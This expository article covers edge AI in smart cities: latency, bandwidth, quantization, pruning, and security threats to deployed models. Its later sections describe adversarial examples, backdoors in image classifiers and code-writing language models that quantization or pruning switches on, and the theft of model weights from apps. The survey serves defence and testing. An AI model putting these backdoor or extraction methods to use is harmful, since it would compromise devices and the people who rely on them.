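# Edge AI in smart cities: deep learning on devices and the security risks it creates

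## What is edge AI, and why do cities use it?

Edge AI means running a trained neural network on or near the device that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. The device may be a traffic camera, a phone, a payment terminal, a medical wearable or the computer in a car. *Edge AI* (Gill, Golec and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of moving computation closer to users to the 1990s, when companies placed servers near their customers to deliver web pages and video, and dates research on edge AI itself from 2014.

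Cities own many sensors spread over a wide area. *Edge AI for Smart Cities* (2025), a review of 241 papers and reports, describes uses of edge AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, buildings and environmental monitoring. A city camera, for example, counts vehicles or flags an unattended bag and reports the result to a control room. A payment terminal compares a shopper's face with enrolled faces and charges the matching account. A heart monitor or glucose sensor raises an alarm when it detects a dangerous pattern in the wearer's readings. A self-driving car detects lanes, signs and pedestrians, and steers and brakes accordingly.

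Strangers can walk up to most of these sensors, and some of the devices end up in their possession. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting security problem as falling between two fields that have had little contact. AI security researchers study training data and algorithms but give little attention to the device. Embedded security specialists protect a device's built-in software, cryptographic keys and communications, but their field developed without having to account for neural networks.

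### Neural networks, weights and gradients

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Numbers go in (for a picture, the brightness of every pixel) and pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A two-layer network fits on one line:

h = max(0, Wx + b), z = Vh + c

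Here x is the picture, h is the intermediate result, and z is the list of scores, perhaps one for "bus" and one for "bicycle". The stored numbers W, b, V and c are the weights. Real networks have many more layers and from thousands to billions of weights.

Training finds the network's weights. The training program runs a labelled example through the network, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change if any one weight rose slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Inference runs the trained network once on new data, with the weights fixed. Edge devices mostly do inference, which takes far less computation than training.

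### Where the model runs

In cloud inference, the device sends its data over the internet to a data centre, which runs the model and returns the answer. An edge server is a separate computer close to the devices, for instance at a mobile base station or in a roadside cabinet. It usually serves many devices at once. Fog computing, a related term that Cisco introduced in 2012, refers to a layer of routers and gateways that process data between the cloud and the devices. In on-device inference, the camera, phone or car runs the model on its own processor. TinyML (tiny machine learning) is on-device inference on a microcontroller, the kind of single-chip computer that runs a thermostat or a toy.

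Microcontrollers are very small computers. For *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues took measurements in 2022 on four typical boards with 128 to 384 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of permanent storage. Their smallest model, which recognises two spoken wake words, took up 19 kilobytes. Their largest, which tells whether a picture contains a person, took up 301 kilobytes and needed more working memory than the smallest board had.

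Where a model runs also determines who can physically reach its weights. A cloud operator keeps them in a guarded building, but an operator who runs the model in a cabinet or camera has to store them on that device. A fleet (all the deployed devices that share a model or software) may hold thousands of identical copies.

### Four reasons to process data locally

Vehicle engineers care about edge AI mainly because it reduces delay. If a car travelling at 50 km/h sends a picture to a server and waits 100 milliseconds for the reply, it moves about 1.4 metres before it can react. That delay is realistic on a mobile network. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Aghababaiyan, Gozalvez and Coll-Perales, 2026) cites 5G road tests in which the delay was 54 to 150 milliseconds with a cloud data centre and 8 to 20 with a server next to the base station. Fixed networks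 are faster. *Vehicular Cloud Computing* (2025) takes 35 milliseconds as typical for a round trip within North America and 70 for one across the Atlantic.

An edge server does not always save much time, though. In *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction*, Sharma, Akselsen and colleagues (2026) sent small sensor messages over a public operator's network in Norway. They measured an average of 44.6 milliseconds to an edge server, 47.7 to the faster of two Norwegian cloud regions and 78.5 to a cloud region in Sweden. The car at 50 km/h travels only four centimetres in the time the edge server saves over the faster Norwegian region. At a remote site with a weak 4G signal, every cloud region took around 660 milliseconds, in which the car would travel nine metres.

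The case for computing inside the car therefore rests more on poor coverage and occasional long delays than on the average delay. Aghababaiyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a queueing model, where cloud delays average 40 to 52 milliseconds but one message in a hundred takes longer than 76 to 89. They conclude that tasks with a deadline of 10 or 30 milliseconds belong in the vehicle, but add that a busy on-board processor can miss those deadlines too. Local processing avoids the network delay, but on a weak chip the computation can take longer than that delay would have.

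A camera filming in full high definition at 30 frames per second needs about 4 megabits per second of bandwidth, according to the vendor Fortinet's planning guide, *Bandwidth per camera or live view*. If a city sends all the video elsewhere, a thousand such cameras need 4 gigabits per second, or about 43 terabytes a day. Bengaluru has more than 5,000 safety cameras, which would need about 20 gigabits per second at that rate. At 10 frames per second and low quality, Fortinet's figure falls to 1.2 megabits per second per camera.

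Processing the video near the camera saves far more bandwidth. In *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence*, Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 cameras under several arrangements. Compressing the video and analysing it at nearby edge sites cut traffic by about 68 percent compared with processing the raw streams centrally. Analysing it on the premises and sending mainly short descriptions cut traffic by 98.8 percent. They work for NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for this, and they call their numbers illustrative, but the direction is hardly in doubt, since a line of text is much smaller than a video. A city that also archives its footage centrally still has to send it over the network, so it saves server time but little bandwidth.

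The sources appear to disagree about privacy. Gill and colleagues argue that sending biometric or health data to central servers exposes it in transit and in storage, and that local processing makes the whole system more secure. Oesch and colleagues argue that models on small edge devices are more vulnerable to tampering and theft than models in data centres. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the data and the second is about the model and the device. The privacy gain also depends on what the device stores or shares. A camera that counts cars and deletes the frames reveals little, but footage can still be stolen from a camera that stores clips or offers a live view to anyone with the password.

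The fourth reason is that a local model keeps working when the connection fails. A heart monitor must still raise its alarm in a lift, and a car must still brake in a tunnel. *Edge AI for Smart Cities* adds that many of a city's devices cannot stay connected to a distant data centre.

### What devices can run in 2026

At the bottom of the range, *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (Yadav, 2026) tests a classifier with 420,000 weights on two microcontrollers. The classifier sorts small pictures into six kinds of scene, such as bathroom or staircase. It fits on the chips because it is quantized, meaning its numbers are stored with fewer bits. Further up, *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) measures a vision-language model with about two billion weights, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer in ordinary language.

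| Device | Model | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2040 microcontroller | Scene classifier | 1.8 s | 0.027 J above idle |
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | Scene classifier | 0.15 s | 0.016 J above idle |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI accelerator | Vision-language model | 9.7 s | 64 J |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Vision-language model | 5.6 s | 78 J |

The Raspberry Pi drew 6.6 watts and the Jetson 13.5. On 25 questions with checkable answers, about colours, counts and the text on signs, the model got 60 percent right on the Raspberry Pi and 64 percent on the Jetson, a difference of one question. Without its accelerator, the Raspberry Pi needed 23 seconds per answer. It also slowed down from heat after about a quarter of an hour in a room at 20 °C, and the heat problem would be worse in a sealed box on a lamp post in summer.

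Memory is the other limit. Hugging Face's tutorial *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson* (2026) uses a different two-billion-weight model, whose weights alone take up about five gigabytes. The model can handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments, or the equivalent pieces of an image) at a time on the larger Jetson boards, but the tutorial allows only 256 on the smallest. A single picture in Liao and colleagues' tests took up about 1,200 tokens, so pictures have to be shrunk to fit on that board.

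A large board can run models with billions of weights. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) studies vision-language models with one to twelve billion weights, mainly on the Jetson AGX Thor, which has 128 gigabytes of memory. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) used the same board to time models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The fastest took a median of 77 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, and several others took more than 400.

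A street camera could use a small vision-language model to check every few seconds whether an underpass has flooded, but such a model should not control a car's brakes. Engineers still use compact, single-task networks for work that requires processing every frame.

### The path of a camera frame

*Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (Sharma, Naman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test version of one such network, a traffic system for Bengaluru. In it, 42 Raspberry Pis replay recorded footage as 100 camera streams, and nine Jetson boards analyse more than 2,000 frames per second in total. The smaller of the two Jetson types handles about 200 frames per second, or eight cameras. Each frame passes through six stages, and an attacker could interfere at any of them.

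1. The camera's sensor turns light into pixel values, and the camera compresses the frames into a video stream. Anyone in the street can change the scene itself, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision model err.
2. The stream travels over a local network to the roadside computer. An attacker on that link can substitute other footage. This is an injection attack, and the camera plays no part in it.
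3. The computer decodes the video and prepares the frames for the model, grouping those of several cameras together. Malicious software at this point can alter the pixels after they have left the camera.
4. The model, a compact object detector, returns a box and a label for each vehicle. An attacker who reaches the storage can copy the weights or replace them, and one who holds the board can measure its power use while the model runs. Such leakage through timing, power or radio emissions is a side channel.
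5. A tracking program gives each vehicle a number that persists from frame to frame, and counts. An attacker who controls the software can leave the model alone and change the count.
6. Every 5 to 30 seconds the computer sends a short summary to the city's server, which forecasts traffic a few minutes ahead. An attacker on this network can forge, delay or block the message.

In the Bengaluru design, the boards retrain the detector on local images, and federated learning merges their updates without collecting the raw data. The server then sends the merged model back to every board, so anyone who controls that channel can reach all of them at once.

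Protecting the model covers only the fourth stage. Oesch and colleagues similarly point out that a specialised chip can run the model correctly but cannot prevent tampering with the preprocessing or the results.

### Attackers and security goals

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have.

- Choosing inputs (A1): the attacker decides what the sensor picks up and observes the answers that the device gives anyway.
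- Controlling software (A2): the attacker runs or controls an application, a driver or the operating system, outside whatever part of the processor the designers have isolated.
- Holding the device (A3): the attacker can read its storage, try its debugging connections, measure its power use and radio emissions, and attempt to disturb its computation.
- Opening the chips in a laboratory (A4): the attacker can also remove a chip's packaging and probe the circuits inside.

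A pedestrian with a printed pattern is at the first level, and a thief with a ladder is at the third. The levels are not strictly ordered, because some attacks that disturb a chip's computation need only software, and a person who holds a device does not automatically control its isolated part. Anyone making a security claim also has to state the attacker's budget, by which Oesch and colleagues mean the number of queries or measurements, the time, the equipment and the number of captured devices. They treat a corrupted supplier and a stolen signing key (the secret that marks an update as genuine) separately from the four levels, because both undermine the release process that the levels assume is sound.

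The defender wants to preserve four things. Secrecy means that outsiders do not obtain the weights or the keys. Integrity means that the device runs only the approved model, settings and updates. Correct answers require the device to carry out the computation faithfully and the model to withstand inputs altered to mislead it. Oesch and colleagues list these two requirements separately. Availability means that the device works when people need it.

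A device can meet one of these goals and fail another. Keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it against a misleading picture. A model with a valid signature from its maker can still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Even without an attacker, a device may not compute a model's outputs faithfully. Yadav had to repair a memory error in a chip vendor's code before the ESP32-S3 exactly matched the reference software's outputs, and the RP2040 never matched them.

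The goals can also conflict. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, which protects secrecy, but Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who triggers this response on purpose may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment. Quarantining a healthy drone because of a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack. The researchers' formal goals do not include availability, although it may well matter most for a medical device or a car.

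### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer

Attackers differ in knowledge as well as in access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can therefore compute a gradient that measures how the model's answer changes with each pixel of an image. Training uses the same calculation to measure how the error changes with each weight. The attacker can use the gradient to find a small alteration that makes the answer wrong. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example.

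In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the model's weights. Instead, the attacker observes the model's answers to chosen inputs, or develops the attack on a similar model and hopes it also works on the target. Adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others that do the same task, even when the architectures differ. This is called transfer, and it does not always happen.

A single captured device is useful to an attacker because an attack developed on it can transfer to the rest of the fleet. Suppose a thief takes one camera off its pole and recovers the weights. The thief can then prepare white-box attacks on that model at leisure, and every other camera with the same weights will respond to the same picture in the same way. Using the attack on those cameras requires only the lowest level of access, a place in front of the lens. Giving each device a slightly different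 model might stop the attack from spreading, but separately trained models often share weaknesses, and Oesch and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such variety would protect a fleet.

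## How is a neural network shrunk to fit a device, and does that weaken it?

A trained network typically stores more 32-bit numbers than a small chip can hold, so engineers compress it before installing it. They store each number with fewer bits (quantization), delete parts of the network (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). The compressed network, which is usually the version a thief would recover from a street camera, computes a slightly different function from the original. That difference can change how easily an altered input fools the model, and an attacker can also use it to hide behaviour that appears only after compression.

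### Quantization

In *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), Das, Cheng and colleagues define quantization by a short rule:

q = round(r/S) + Z

Here r is the original number, S is the step size, and Z is the integer that stands for zero. Any result outside the available integers is rounded to the nearest available integer. Suppose the values in a layer run from -1.00 to 1.55. Eight bits give the integers 0 to 255, so S = 2.55/255 = 0.01, and Z = 100 places -1.00 at 0 and 1.55 at 255. The number 0.337 becomes round(33.7) + 100 = 134. Converting 134 back gives (134 - 100) × 0.01 = 0.34, an error of 0.003. For values between -1.00 and 1.55, the error never exceeds half a step, or 0.005.

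Storing each weight as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one reduces its size from four bytes to one. A network with 25 million weights therefore shrinks from 100 MB to 25 MB, plus a little space for the step sizes. At 4 bits it would need 12.5 MB.

The device also has to quantize the intermediate results that pass between layers, and their range depends on the input. Engineers usually estimate this range by running sample images through the network, a process called calibration. One extreme value can widen the range and make rounding coarser for every other value. If the range were -1.00 to 24.50, the step would grow to 0.1 and 0.337 would be rounded to 0.3. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, blames this effect for a loss of accuracy in DETR, an object detector. At 8 bits, its mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 to 0.24.

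Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network. Quantization-aware training imitates the rounding during some extra training so that the weights adapt to it. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a tiny network that reads the number on a speed-limit sign. Without extra training, the network kept its accuracy of about 90.5 percent at 8 and 6 bits but lost about 31 percentage points with 3-bit weights. Quantization-aware training brought the 3-bit version back to 88.8 percent. With 2-bit weights, the network lost at least 10 points even after the extra training.

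### Pruning and distillation

Engineers prune a network by removing its least important parts, judged for example by the size of their weights, and retraining the rest. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. An ordinary chip still multiplies by those zeros, so the network may run no faster. Structured pruning makes the network smaller by removing whole channels, each consisting of a filter and its output.

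Distillation starts with a new, smaller network, the student. The student learns from the correct labels and also from the scores that the large network, the teacher, gives to every possible answer:

total error = error on the labels + λ × distance from the teacher's scores

The number λ sets how much weight the teacher's scores get in training. These scores carry more information than a label because they show, for instance, that a given bus looks rather like a lorry. In one example from Das and colleagues' survey, four networks together identified leaf diseases with 99.15 percent accuracy. A phone-sized student trained with them as its teacher reached 98.53 percent, or 97.46 percent after 8-bit quantization.

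Park and colleagues combined pruning with distillation on the detector that finds the signs. They pruned it in six steps, retraining after each, and recorded which channels they had removed. They then discarded the retrained weights, removed the same channels from a copy of the original network, and retrained the copy once with the original as its teacher. The pruning removed 60 percent of the detector's 1.77 million weights. On footage from a camera that had supplied no training images, the system recognised 95.3 percent of the signs, compared with 95.5 percent with the unpruned detector.

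Pruning weakens some networks much more than others. Das and colleagues pruned six networks that label every pixel of an image, and cut their storage by 62 percent on average. One shrank from 131 to 27 MB with no loss of accuracy, while another's accuracy fell from 75 to 55 percent. They also removed one percent of the channels in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, but its file grew from 508 to 612 MB. This happened because the file format packs weights in blocks of 256, and layers that no longer fitted the blocks stayed at higher precision.

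### Conversion to a device format

A compressed network still has to run on a particular chip. Engineers export it from the training software to an exchange format such as ONNX, and a compiler then merges layers, selects routines for the chip and writes the final file. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (Samson, 2026) lists TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime and Apple's Core ML among the common systems for running such files. Some chips require a specific numerical precision. Google's Edge TPU, which draws about 2 watts, works only with 8-bit integers (*Physics at the Edge*, 2026).

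Conversion can fail without warning. Shin quantized an image classifier and submitted it to Qualcomm's tools for one of its AI chips. The tools compiled and ran the classifier without an error message but ignored his step sizes, and accuracy dropped from 75 percent to 0.5 percent. Qualcomm's own quantization procedure gave 73.5 percent. The compiler for a chip from another vendor, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is the safer failure. Das and colleagues had a milder problem with the default quantization in PyTorch, a common training program. A network with 26.1 million weights shrank only from 104.5 MB to 104.3 MB because the software could not fully quantize that type of network.

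### Savings in delay and energy, and their cost in accuracy

Shin timed the ResNet-50 classifier on several processors. Park and colleagues measured their pruned sign detector on three setups of one board. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) covers a network that controls two robot arms.

| Device | Network | Before | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | ResNet-50 | 145 ms (32 bits) | 79 ms |
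| Jetson AGX Orin, main processor | ResNet-50 | 38 ms (32 bits) | 18 ms |
| i.MX8M Nano, main processor | ResNet-50 | 680 ms (32 bits) | 1,123 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin, graphics processor, implicit conversion | Sign detector | 2.79 ms, 31.8 mJ (16 bits) | 2.67 ms, 30.0 mJ |
| Jetson AGX Orin, graphics processor, explicit conversion | Sign detector | 2.79 ms, 31.8 mJ (16 bits) | 3.91 ms, 42.5 mJ |
| Jetson AGX Orin, built-in AI accelerator | Sign detector | not measured | 2.06 ms, 22.1 mJ |
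| Jetson Orin Nano Super | Robot-arm controller | 17.9 ms (16 bits) | 12.7 ms |

The i.MX8M Nano became slower because its processor lacks an instruction for multiplying and adding several 8-bit numbers at once. On the Jetson's graphics processor, explicit conversion fixes the precision at every step and forces extra reformatting, which takes more time than the smaller numbers save.

Large reported savings often come from several changes at once. The robot controller took 114 milliseconds at 32 bits, nine times as long as at 8 bits, but the 32-bit version ran in slower software. The controller's 8-bit file was only 0.9 percent smaller than the 16-bit one because the conversion quantized just part of the network. Park and colleagues' system takes 9.7 milliseconds per frame, and the detector takes about two of those. Most of the rest is spent resizing pictures, processing detection boxes and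 moving data, so shrinking the detector further would barely speed up the system.

The loss of accuracy varies as much as the gain in speed. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes three networks used to detect falls, all quantized to 8 bits for the same board, an AMD Kria K26. The person detector fell from 74.5 to 74.0 percent, the network that locates joints from 93 to 84 percent, and the fall detector from 97 to 76 percent. By contrast, a classifier in *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) stayed at 94.5 percent on a Jetson Orin NX after quantization-aware training.

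The smallest devices lose the most accuracy, largely because they also need small networks and small images. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) compiles published results for object detectors. A Hailo accelerator reaches an mAP of 0.49 in 15 milliseconds, and a Coral USB stick reaches 0.30 in 37 milliseconds. The fastest microcontroller setups take 100 to 660 milliseconds and reach only 0.07 to 0.17.

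### Robustness of compressed models

A compressed model can keep its accuracy on clean pictures but lose it on poor ones. *Recti-Q* (2026) calls this the quantization-induced robustness gap and gives the example of a quantized model that, with no attacker involved, misread a degraded stop sign as "no entrance". Rain and dirt are everyday conditions for a street camera.

In theory, rounding could also make a network more vulnerable to attack. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that an attacker's alteration can combine with the rounding error in each layer and grow as it passes through the network. The paper does not support this argument with measurements, and rounding errors can also cancel out.

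Several experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Breaking TinyML* (2026), Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues compare their own attack with earlier results by Costa and Pinto. All the experiments used a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, accuracy was 85 to 88 percent. The table shows the accuracy under attack.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | 32-bit model | 8-bit model |
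|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, limited change per pixel | Confidence scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen label only | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Chosen label only | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| PGD on an imitation model | Chosen label only | 40.2% | 38.0% |

Quantization looks like a strong defence in the first two rows. ZOO estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to a picture and measuring how the scores change. Rounding interferes with this estimate. In the worked example, a value inside the network can move from 0.337 to 0.339 and still become 134, so the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. At 0.345 the integer jumps to 135, and no gradient exists at the jump itself.

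However, a larger alteration still crosses the steps and can produce a wrong answer. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which do not need confidence scores, fooled the 8-bit model about as often as the 32-bit one. Rounding did make their search harder, and both needed alterations of about 0.08 of the brightness range on the 8-bit model, compared with 0.01 for the Boundary Attack and 0.03 for GeoDA on the 32-bit model.

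Huckelberry and colleagues got around the hidden gradient by training an ordinary, unquantized imitation of the target from its answers. They computed adversarial examples on the imitation and then ran them through the target. With changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, accuracy fell to 38 percent on the 8-bit model and 40 percent on the 32-bit one. Rounding had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness. These figures suggest that both versions share the weakness, although the researchers conclude that their attack exploits flaws specific to quantized hardware.

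The same result suggests that a thief with only the full-precision model could prepare attacks on the compressed one. But Costa and Pinto had found that attacks transfer poorly to quantized models, so the evidence conflicts. An attack's effect also depends on the task. On a network that only decides whether a picture contains a person, Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy at most from 86 to 73 percent. They fed the pictures in electronically, and an attack using a printed pattern in front of a lens would be harder.

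*Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) reports mixed results for 16-bit quantization of networks that their designers had scrambled to resist attack. Resistance was a few percent lower at moderate settings of the scrambling method (55.3 instead of 58.3 percent in one case) and higher at strong settings. Rounding to 16 bits is mild, so these results are little evidence of what happens at 8 bits.

Results for pruned networks are also mixed. Park and colleagues' detector performed almost as well with an unfamiliar camera as the network it was pruned from. Das and colleagues pruned a language model and partly retrained it, and it scored 71 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions, but it gave the same answer to 97 percent of them. With both answers weighted equally, its accuracy was 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. Neither experiment involved an attacker, so the results don't show how easily someone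 could fool a pruned model.

### Hidden behaviour that compression switches on

An attacker who supplies a model can make it behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation*. They trained a single set of weights to give correct answers at 32 bits and wrong answers after rounding. One classifier scored 93.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at 32 bits and 10 percent, the same as guessing, at 8 bits. In a subtler version, a small white square in the corner of a picture triggered a backdoor. The square produced the attacker's chosen answer 11 percent of the time at 32 bits and 99 percent at 8 bits, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 91 percent.

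Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. In the worked example, every number from 0.335 to 0.345 becomes 134, so anyone can move a weight within that interval without changing the quantized model. The researchers first trained a model to write insecure program code, then calculated such an interval for every weight that quantization would round. They then retrained the model to write secure code, and after each adjustment they moved any weight that had left its interval back inside it. The full-precision model became harmless, but quantizing it still produced the same malicious model as before.

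The published version of such a model can look better than the original. StarCoder-3b, a model for writing code, produced secure code 70.5 percent of the time before the attack. The tampered version produced secure code 82.6 percent of the time at full precision, and also did better on two programming tests. Once quantized to 8 bits, it produced secure code only 2.8 percent of the time.

This method needs exact intervals, which popular file formats do not allow. GGUF, the format used by the programs llama.cpp and ollama, adjusts each step size to all the weights in a block, so changing one weight can alter how the others are rounded. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used approximate intervals instead, letting most weights move only between their original and rounded values. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF variants. The gap between the full-precision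 and quantized versions reached 88.7 percentage points for generating insecure code and 85 for inserting content chosen by the attacker.

Pruning can also trigger malicious behavior hidden in a model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a model that turns malicious when a user prunes it with any of the three methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The attacker does not need to know which method the user will choose.

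The person who compresses a model may also be the attacker. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that inserts a backdoor into a clean model by choosing whether to round selected weights up or down. The attack requires neither poisoned training data nor retraining. Inspecting the original model would not reveal the backdoor, because it is added only during compression.

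*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) confirms that compressing a model to 8 bits is enough to activate a backdoor. The backdoor, again tested on image classifiers, had a negligible effect at 32 bits and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at 8. All these attacks require a role in supplying or compressing the model, which a passer-by with a printed pattern does not have. A city that downloads a free model and has a contractor compress it gives both the supplier and the contractor that opportunity.

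### Testing the version that ships

Testing a model at full precision does not test the version that the device will run. Engineers should build the final file, load it onto the device and repeat the tests there. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) does this for a fruit detector, building each file on the board that will run it and then measuring accuracy again. Repeating the tests would catch the Qualcomm failure, Hong and colleagues' collapsed classifier and, if the tests included security checks, the insecure code.

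Measured accuracy depends on how the test is run. Shin found that a sample of 1,000 images overstated accuracy by almost 10 points compared with the full set of 50,000. Resizing the images differently changed accuracy by about one point, roughly nine times the effect of quantization. Robustness tests should include degraded images and attacks prepared on an unquantized model that imitates the target, since an attack that relies on gradients or scores may fail against the quantized model only because of its rounding.

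A network needs to be tested on each kind of chip in a fleet. When Shin ran the same 8-bit model file on chips with different integer routines, their results differed on about 4 percent of images, although the 32-bit versions agreed on all 1,000. The errors cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not reveal the difference. Some cars use two different chips to check each other, and such differences could be mistaken for faults.

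An accuracy test cannot find a backdoor if its trigger is absent from the test pictures. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) finds that backdoor detectors work less well on quantized models. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, retraining the whole network could remove the hidden behaviour, but retraining only the last layer did not. Full retraining requires suitable data and computing power. *ReQOR* (2026) offers a less demanding repair for language models. It compares the quantized model's internal workings with those of the full-precision version on a few harmless inputs, and corrects the differences. The repair works only if the full-precision version behaves as intended, so a backdoor that is active at both precisions would survive.

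## Can a model be stolen from the device it runs on?

A model can be stolen from the device it runs on. With many phone apps, a thief only has to download and unpack the app. Reading the weights out of a running chip is far harder, and the best-documented attack of this kind on Nvidia's edge boards recovered only a small part of one network. Researchers call all such attacks model extraction, whether the attacker obtains an exact copy or trains a working imitation. The result and the choice of defence both depend mostly on the attacker's access.

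### Imitating a model from its answers

An attacker who can only choose inputs and observe answers (A1) can still train an imitation. The method is distillation with somebody else's model as the teacher. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, describe it as minimising a total error:

total error = ℓ(M′(x₁), M(x₁)) + … + ℓ(M′(x_N), M(x_N))

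Here M is the target, M′ is the imitation, x₁ to x_N are the attacker's inputs, and ℓ measures how far apart the two models' answers are. The attacker needs no correct labels because the target's answers serve as labels. The imitation ends up with different weights from the target but gives mostly the same answers.

In *SoK*, a review that also reran published attacks, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached accuracies of 92 to 94 percent with the ML-Doctor toolkit, using its own research models. They had also collected eight models in a suitable format from real apps, but none would load, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products.

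Nayan and colleagues give 10,000 queries as an example of an efficient attack. A detector that handles 30 frames per second could answer them in under six minutes if the attacker could feed it pictures and read its labels. A passer-by can't do this with a traffic system like Bengaluru's, which sends only summaries to the city's server. Someone who owns the device, or has an app that contains the same model, can query it as often as they like.

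A defender can limit the number of queries, round or withhold the confidence scores, or look for suspicious patterns. In tests, PRADA, which detects such patterns, often caught every abnormal series of queries, but attackers have evaded it by using ordinary public photographs. Other defences falsify some answers. One of these, adaptive misinformation, gives misleading answers to inputs unlike the training data, and it reduced one imitation model's accuracy to 14.3 percent. But a street camera also sees unfamiliar things in normal use, and would then give its owner wrong answers. In Nayan and colleagues' measurements on an Intel computer, this defence raised energy use from 0.8 to 29 joules, which a battery-powered sensor could hardly sustain.

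### Copying the model file

A thief can get a phone app's model without access to anyone else's device, because the app store supplies a copy. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found models in 1,468 of them. They counted a model as protected only if its file was encrypted, which they judged by how random its bytes looked. Nayan and colleagues later ran the same tool on about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards.

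| Study | What it counts | Stored without encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Apps that contain models | 602 of 1,468 (41%) |
| Sun and colleagues | Models | 4,254 of 6,522 (65%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | Models, including every copy | 48.8% of about 16,500 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Distinct models | 33.8% of about 3,000 |

Sun and colleagues print 77 percent for the second row, but their counts give 65 percent. The often-quoted 41 percent is a share of apps, so it is not comparable with the later study's percentages, which are shares of models. Nayan and colleagues' two figures differ because many apps contain the same file. By their numbers, each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average, and each of the others about four times. They also found that the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023, although better protection had become available.

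A copied model file is useful only if the thief can work out what inputs the model expects and what its outputs mean. Software can do much of this work. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify extracted models from apps together with the code that uses them, and got 82.73 percent of the models to run.

Models built into a device's own software are less exposed, but researchers have extracted these too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) catalogues the hundreds of models that Apple ships inside its operating systems. Extracting them automatically requires Apple's firmware images or a jailbroken device. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports recovering the model from SafetyCore, an Android service that screens images for sensitive content, by examining stored files without running them. A camera maker that publishes unencrypted firmware gives attackers a similar way to extract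 its models.

### Encryption and its key

Encrypting a model file adds little overhead. Nayan and colleagues decrypted one megabyte in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption stops a thief from collecting models in bulk if the key is stored separately. But some developers ship the key, or the licence that unlocks the model, in the same package.

However well the key is hidden, the processor normally needs the weights in readable form. The decrypted model therefore appears in memory when the app uses it, and an attacker who controls the phone's software (A2) can copy it then. Sun and colleagues tried this on 82 protected models. They were able to start the relevant function for 29 and extracted 18 of those 29, or 62 percent, though the paper prints 66. These 18 models were in 347 apps. One lending app had encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package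 again, but the readable models still appeared in memory.

The 62 percent excludes models that the researchers could not start, and they extracted only 22 percent of all 82. Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and obtained no complete, usable one. Some apps resisted the tool, and others required a local phone number or bank account to run the model. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), which develops watermarks for models already on devices, the same approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Memory extraction works, but it takes manual effort for each app.

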